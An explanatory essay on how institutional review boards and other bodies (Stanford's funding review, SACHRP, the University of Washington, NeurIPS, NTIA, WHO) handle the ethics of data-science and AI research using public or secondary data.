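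The respondents disagreed most about the newspaper comments. In another scenario, researchers copied such comments by hand, which the newspaper's terms allowed, and studied the political views of individual commenters. Only 4.5% expected that project to go to the full board, against 32.5% for the scraping project, even though the scraping project would have reported only overall public sentiment. Many boards seem to care more about how researchers get the data than about what they learn about individuals, as Metcalf and Crawford argued. But the Common Rule's test does not include a site's terms of service, so these boards would be adding their own condition. They would also disagree about what it implied, since respondents who chose opposite classifications cited the terms as a key factor.

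A project on mobile phone locations also fits the diagnosis. A phone company would supply the data without telling its customers, and researchers would study how groups moved around a city without collecting additional identifying information. 69% of respondents expected the project to be exempt or not to count as human subjects research. The New York taxi records show why such treatment may be too lax.

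Other answers suggest that boards do not automatically approve research using public data. One project would combine posts from an open health forum with tweets to predict mental health conditions, and might collect identifying information. About 37% of respondents expected it to go to the full board, compared with 2% for a project collecting political tweets. Many respondents seem to have noticed the linking of data, the sensitive subject or both. Even so, 46% expected the health project to be exempt or outside the rule.

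The survey therefore supports Metcalf and Crawford's view that boards were badly prepared for data science, but it supports the critics of IRBs almost as well. The National Research Council's committee had complained that boards were inconsistent, and in the survey they predicted every possible outcome for the same newspaper comments. More review by the same boards would probably produce more inconsistent decisions.

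These figures are rough because the sample was self-selected and only 40 to 46 people answered for each project. Respondents predicted what their boards would do, and Zimmer and Chapman had no actual decisions to compare with the predictions. The projects also differed in several ways, so the contrast between the two newspaper studies could come from the scraping, the terms of service or the purpose of the research. The new Common Rule took general effect in the middle of the survey, so early and late respondents may have had different rules in mind.

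An earlier survey by Vitak, Proferes, Shilton and Ashktorab, *Ethics Regulation in Social Computing Research* (2017), covered 59 IRBs. Zimmer and Chapman cite it as evidence that boards were finding research on online data increasingly difficult, but they do not compare its results with their own. The two surveys make it more likely that the difficulty is real, but neither is large enough to show how common it is across the country, and they do not show whether boards have improved.

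### What users want and what approval settles

PERVADE also surveyed users of dating apps, Instagram and Reddit, with a separate survey for each (Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak, 2023, *When Research Is the Context*). Participants rated short descriptions of research projects that varied in details such as purpose, type of content and the researchers' field. Unlike the IRB survey, this design can separate the effects of these details. The importance of most details differed between platforms, but consent had the largest effect on all three. The projects were imaginary, so the results don't show how many people would object to a real one.

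The Common Rule gives researchers little reason to ask for that consent, because asking counts as interacting with people, while downloading their public posts does not. Zimmer and Chapman's survey included three projects that would have obtained full consent, and only one of the 131 answers about them was "not human subjects research". Those projects also used more private data, which explains some of the difference from the answers about other projects. But a team that wants to avoid IRB review is still better off not asking for consent.

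Shilton, Moss, Gilbert and colleagues, including Metcalf and Zimmer, took up this problem in *Excavating Awareness and Power in Data Science* (2021). They argued that pervasive data research is hard to trust for two connected reasons: people do not know that researchers are studying them, and the researchers depend on data that companies gather through surveillance. Ethnographers had to confront the colonial history of their methods, and the paper used them as a model for how data scientists should think about who knows about a study and who has power over whom. PERVADE also produced a decision support tool to help researchers work through ethical choices. Both the approach and the tool depend on researchers being willing to use them, so they are weaker safeguards than a board that can reject a study.

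A board's approval can also leave the main ethical question open. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released a study, later published as *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (2018). They trained a program on photos from public dating profiles. Given one photo of a gay man and one of a straight man, it identified the gay man 81% of the time, while human judges did so 61% of the time. Gay rights groups condemned the work as dangerous. Wang and Kosinski replied that they were warning people about something companies and governments could already do.

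Stanford's IRB had approved the study, but in a November 2017 post for PERVADE, *"The study has been approved by the IRB"*, Metcalf argued that approval did not settle whether it was ethical. The Common Rule's structure supports his argument. If a government adopted the study's method, gay people elsewhere, especially in countries that punish homosexuality, would probably be at greater risk than the people in the photos. The rule keeps boards from weighing long-range effects like this, though it lets them weigh the value of a warning. The study closely resembles the dating-site project in Zimmer and Chapman's survey, which two-thirds of respondents expected to go to the full board. But a full board that followed the rule to the letter could have spent a long time on the privacy of the people in the photos and never considered whether the method could be used against other gay people, the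 question that made the study notorious.

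## Proposals to extend review to data science, and what became of them

Some proposals to review data research outside the IRB system are older than Metcalf and Crawford's paper. In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo suggested that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", small committees with varied expertise that would judge a company's research on its customers' data by principles fixed in advance. Calo called the idea a thought experiment, but Tene and Polonetsky, in *Beyond IRBs*, trace its influence in the Obama administration's draft Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act of 2015. The bill, which Congress never passed, would have required a Privacy Review Board to vet "non-contextual" uses of data, roughly those that do not fit the setting in which people handed the data over. This was close to what Metcalf and Crawford wanted a year later, because the requirement for review depended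 on what a company did with data and not on where the data came from.

### Review boards inside companies

Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome developed Calo's idea in *Beyond the Common Rule* (2015). They proposed a two-track model, with one review process inside the company and another outside it. They considered federal funding an arbitrary criterion for deciding which studies to review. Finding a better criterion was harder because, as Tene and Polonetsky admit, no board could second-guess every operational decision a business makes.

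A company board also has trouble being independent. Tenured professors on a university IRB can reject a colleague's study without fear for their jobs, and nobody can appeal. Employees who review their own employer's products have no such protection. Tene and Polonetsky quote the ethicist Curtis Naser, who says that a body without the "IRB sledgehammer" is merely advisory. The outside track would make review more independent only if the company had to send it the difficult cases and accept its decisions.

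Tene and Polonetsky thought the lack of clear rules also did harm. Companies might hide research that looked ethically tainted, or stop working with universities, and the results would then improve products without adding to public knowledge. This is a real risk, but a review board makes research more open only if companies have a reason to submit their studies.

Facebook's internal review process, announced in October 2014, was an early test of the in-house approach. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied how such work fared across the industry. They interviewed "ethics owners", the people responsible for handling ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. These people had to work within beliefs already strong in their companies, namely that talented staff can be trusted to do the right thing, that technical tools can solve most problems, and that ethics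 must not cost too much in the market. Under these conditions, a company can have an ethics process that changes little about its products and still point to it when someone complains. The interviews can help explain how this happens, but they don't measure how common it is.

In *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a report on ethics review, the World Health Organization notes that nearly every large technology company has an ethics committee, but that many have disbanded their AI ethics teams or given them lower priority in the last few years. The WHO wants governments to check that company boards exercise independent judgement.

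### Stanford's condition on funding

Stanford University instead used grant funding to enforce review, in a scheme that Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme write a statement about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to people elsewhere in the world, and say how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines reads the statement and may discuss it with the researchers. The programme releases the money only after the review is finished.

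An application for funding triggers the review, so nobody has to decide whether the project has human subjects or whether its data are public. The panel can also consider the long-range effects that IRBs are not supposed to weigh. It could have asked about the social media project that Metcalf and Crawford imagined, or about what governments might do with a program that guesses sexual orientation from a face.

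Bernstein and colleagues ran the first year with a large AI grant programme at the university and evaluated it by surveying and interviewing the researchers. Everyone who answered was willing to submit future projects to the panel (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%), and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project (37% to 77%). Intervals this wide imply only about 26 respondents. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, dual use (the risk that others will turn a result to harmful ends) and whether datasets represented the people they were meant to.

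The results are encouraging about the burden on researchers, who would presumably have been less willing to repeat the process if they had found it a waste of time. The evidence that the review works is much weaker. The respondents depended on the programme for money, the people who designed the review also evaluated it, there was no comparison group, and nobody measured whether the final projects were less harmful. A researcher who says that the panel influenced the design may have changed a dataset or just added a paragraph.

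The funding condition also misses cheap research. A student with a laptop needs no grant to download public posts and link them to other records. The Common Rule already lets this kind of work through.

### Rereading the Common Rule

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, took up AI in 2022. It approved one set of answers in July and a revised set in October. In both, it concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". Researchers were relying on exemptions for secondary use that the government had written before Big Data and AI were common.

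The committee changed some of its positions between July and October. In the July version, which HHS still publishes, it called the exemption "particularly problematic" for public social media posts and de-identified medical records, and stated flatly that people whose identifiable private information appears in AI research are human subjects. By October, in SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), it accepted that the exemption could cover much AI research, but warned that this left a gap between compliance and protection.

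The October version also addressed an argument for excluding some people from the definition of a human subject. The Common Rule protects a person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. Someone who scrapes photographs from websites to study faces in general might claim that no photograph is about the person in it. SACHRP thought that the rule's drafters had not intended this test and that applying it would burden everyone. On that reading, the researcher's lack of interest in the individuals photographed would not by itself exclude them from the definition, though the exemption for public data might still cover the study.

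SACHRP also rejected the claim that training or validating an algorithm is not research, except when the algorithm will only ever run on the original dataset. It wrote that if developers intend to use the algorithm on other people, it resembles a new diagnostic test and should get the same oversight.

Sending more studies to IRBs under the present criteria would not necessarily protect people much more. SACHRP expected that most AI studies that reached a board would count as minimal risk, because data collection is now part of everyday life. They would probably get expedited review and a waiver of consent. The board would consider privacy and whether subjects were chosen fairly, but most boards would think they were not allowed to consider harm to groups. If SACHRP was right, the added reviews would produce a good deal of paperwork and few refusals.

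The committee therefore asked HHS for more than a wider definition. It called the promised re-examination of identifiability "overdue" and wanted the definition of private information to reflect how people live online. It also asked whether researchers could now create "virtual subjects" by inferring private facts about people they never name. If so, protection that depends on names would miss much of the problem. The committee also recommended guidance on weighing benefits and harms to groups when HHS decides which AI research to fund. This is close to Stanford's approach, which the committee listed as a useful reference but did not endorse. HHS has not rewritten the definition.

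SACHRP had also warned that leaving these problems to individual institutions would create a patchwork of protections. The University of Washington added to this patchwork on 29 August 2025, when its Human Subjects Division, the office that runs its IRB, announced that it had revised its interpretation of "human subject". Some AI research that reuses de-identified data now needs IRB review where it previously did not. The division explained that AI may re-identify people in such data, and that it wanted the board to reduce this risk.

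The policy covers only AI research that is led by investigators in the School of Medicine and that specifically enrols patients of UW Medicine, the university's health system, or uses its data, which include more than clinical records. It doesn't cover a computer scientist's study of public posts, or a medical researcher's if it uses no UW Medicine patients or data. Metcalf and Crawford's social media project would still go ahead without review under the policy.

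Within that area, the university seems to have gone further than HHS, which does not count data as identifiable merely because some technique could make them identifiable. The university now wants to review some projects before anyone applies such a technique. Institutions may be stricter than the federal rule, so the university did not need to wait for new regulations.

The university's procedure also tries to answer two common complaints about IRBs. One is that boards lack technical knowledge, so the division generally consults AI specialists once a project moves beyond early exploration. The other is that a board sees a plan too early to know what will go wrong. The university divides AI development into three stages:

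- **Discovery:** researchers explore data and try out algorithms.
- **Translation:** they test how well a system performs and look for risks.
- **Deployment:** they use the system in a study that could affect patients' care.

The IRB reviews one stage at a time, and researchers must submit a new application or a modification before each new stage. Discovery and translation usually qualify for expedited review, and a study with no contact with participants can use a shorter form. This reduces the burden somewhat, but a project that reaches patients still needs at least three IRB reviews. The division also says that research on existing data may qualify for a waiver of consent, so many patients will probably never learn that a study used their records.

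### Disclosure at publication

Conferences can ask about ethics review even when no university or funder has done so. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. In a question on research with human subjects, authors report whether their paper describes the risks to participants, whether they told participants about those risks, and whether they obtained approval from an IRB or an equivalent body. They can answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", but under the instructions "N/A" is only for papers that involve neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects.

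If a team builds a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, from public forum posts, it can honestly answer "N/A", because research on public posts usually has no human subjects in the legal sense. That answer may be correct even if the posts are full of medical details. The checklist therefore keeps the boundary that Metcalf and Crawford criticised and applies it to authors in countries where the Common Rule has no force.

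The question is still useful for work that involves people directly. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count showing that papers with crowdworkers seldom mentioned IRB review, and a compulsory question makes review harder to leave unmentioned. But researchers answer it after they have collected the data and finished the experiments, when a conference can still reject the paper but it is too late to protect anyone from the research.

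### Voluntary guidelines for pervasive data

In December 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency with no role in the Common Rule, asked the public whether it should write ethical guidelines for research on pervasive data, the kind that PERVADE studied. NTIA's *Ethical Guidelines for Research Using Pervasive Data* (2024) applied the term whether or not the data were public, aggregated or capable of identifying anyone. This definition set aside the distinctions that keep most data science outside the Common Rule, which NTIA said "was not designed to address all societal risks" from such research.

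The definition could be broad because the guidelines would have been voluntary for researchers, universities and online services. Nobody would have reviewed a project or been able to stop it. NTIA also limited the idea to independent researchers outside the companies that hold the data, so the guidelines would have applied to an outside academic studying Facebook but not to Facebook's own staff experimenting on its users.

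Ethics rules can also give platforms a reason to deny researchers access to data. NTIA pointed out that outside researchers need platform data to study, for example, how technology affects children, and that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to share data for research on systemic risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told NTIA that it supported researcher access that was ethical and protected privacy (CDT 2025). If stricter rules applied only to outsiders, companies would keep studying their users while the public learned less about the results. Voluntary guidelines alone are unlikely to have this effect, but a platform that dislikes a study could cite them when refusing to share data.

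NTIA had promised only to consider writing guidelines. In early 2025 the Institute for Data Democracy and Politics at George Washington University convened a council to work through the disagreements in the public comments. The resulting report, *Ethical Use of Pervasive Data for Research: Actions for Academia and Civil Society* (2025), written by Anna Lenhart, came out in July. It calls on researchers, funders and civil society to support collaboration, pilot projects, assessment and further research. The subtitle suggests that the council did not expect the federal government to lead. The proposed actions need money and volunteers, and like NTIA's proposed guidelines, they give nobody the authority to refuse a study.

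### What WHO recommends for public and secondary data

WHO's report (2026), announced on 21 September, covers only health research, but defines this broadly enough to include studies that use AI to analyse social media posts for health-related purposes. According to WHO, the United Kingdom does not require ethics approval for projects using social media data, while the Indian Council of Medical Research requires review even for the secondary use of health data. India's rule shows that a country can make review of secondary data the norm, at least in medicine.

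WHO does not say which studies an ethics committee must review. One option it describes is to sort projects by risk, as the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act does. Committees would examine projects in the "high" and "unacceptable" categories, and the rest might go through a faster process. Someone would still have to classify each project, and a researcher who does not see what combining datasets could reveal will rate its risk too low. WHO suggests that committees could require an independent risk assessment, which would help but add another burden.

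WHO's experts were also wary of having ethics committees review everything. The volume of AI research could overwhelm the committees, many lack technical expertise, and they often fail to check on a study after approving it. For exempt studies of public or de-identified data, WHO therefore looks to other bodies, such as new specialised committees or data access committees, which decide who may use a particular dataset. A data access committee's power comes from being able to withhold the data, so it has no power over data that anyone can download.

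WHO's most specific recommendations are about linking datasets. It recommends that whoever oversees a project require the researchers to give a scientific justification for linking the data and to document the risk of re-identification. If there is a risk, the researchers should seek specific consent when collecting new data, or contact the people whose data were already collected so that they can opt out. Because contacting them is often impractical, WHO adds that researchers should not use data that carry a clear risk of re-identification.

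Of these proposals, this one comes closest to Metcalf and Crawford's argument, because combining data triggers the safeguards. It would have covered the analysis of New York taxi rides if that had been health research subject to oversight. Applied strictly, though, it would also stop valuable work. WHO itself says that it may be impossible to de-identify genome sequences completely, so the recommendation could prevent researchers from using existing genetic data whenever they cannot reach the donors.

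A case from New Zealand illustrates WHO's concern about linking datasets, even when a committee has approved the study. With approval from a university ethics committee, a clinical researcher obtained chest X-rays from a public health service, de-identified them and shared the collection with researchers worldwide under a data agreement. A later project found that individual X-rays could be linked across datasets, a risk no one had demonstrated when the committee gave its approval. Anyone who held identified X-rays of the same patients could therefore have recognized those patients in the collection. The platforms hosting it were then asked to take it down. WHO does not report that anyone was identified.

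For public websites, WHO repeats guidance from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences that researchers should at least get the site owner's permission, post a notice of the research and obey the terms of use. Some people would learn from the notice about research they would otherwise never hear of. The permission requirement is harder to defend, because it would let a platform veto a study of its own effects on users' health. WHO also suggests that platforms set up independent committees to decide on requests for data, which would be better if the committees really were independent.

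Some reviewers hope that AI can reduce the delay and cost of ethics review by screening applications. WHO cites a test of four large language models by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan. The models gave appropriate information about informed consent but did worse at identifying risks to participants and ways to reduce them. Newer models may do better. But researchers can use the same tools to write their applications, and WHO warns that they could learn to avoid phrases that a model would flag.
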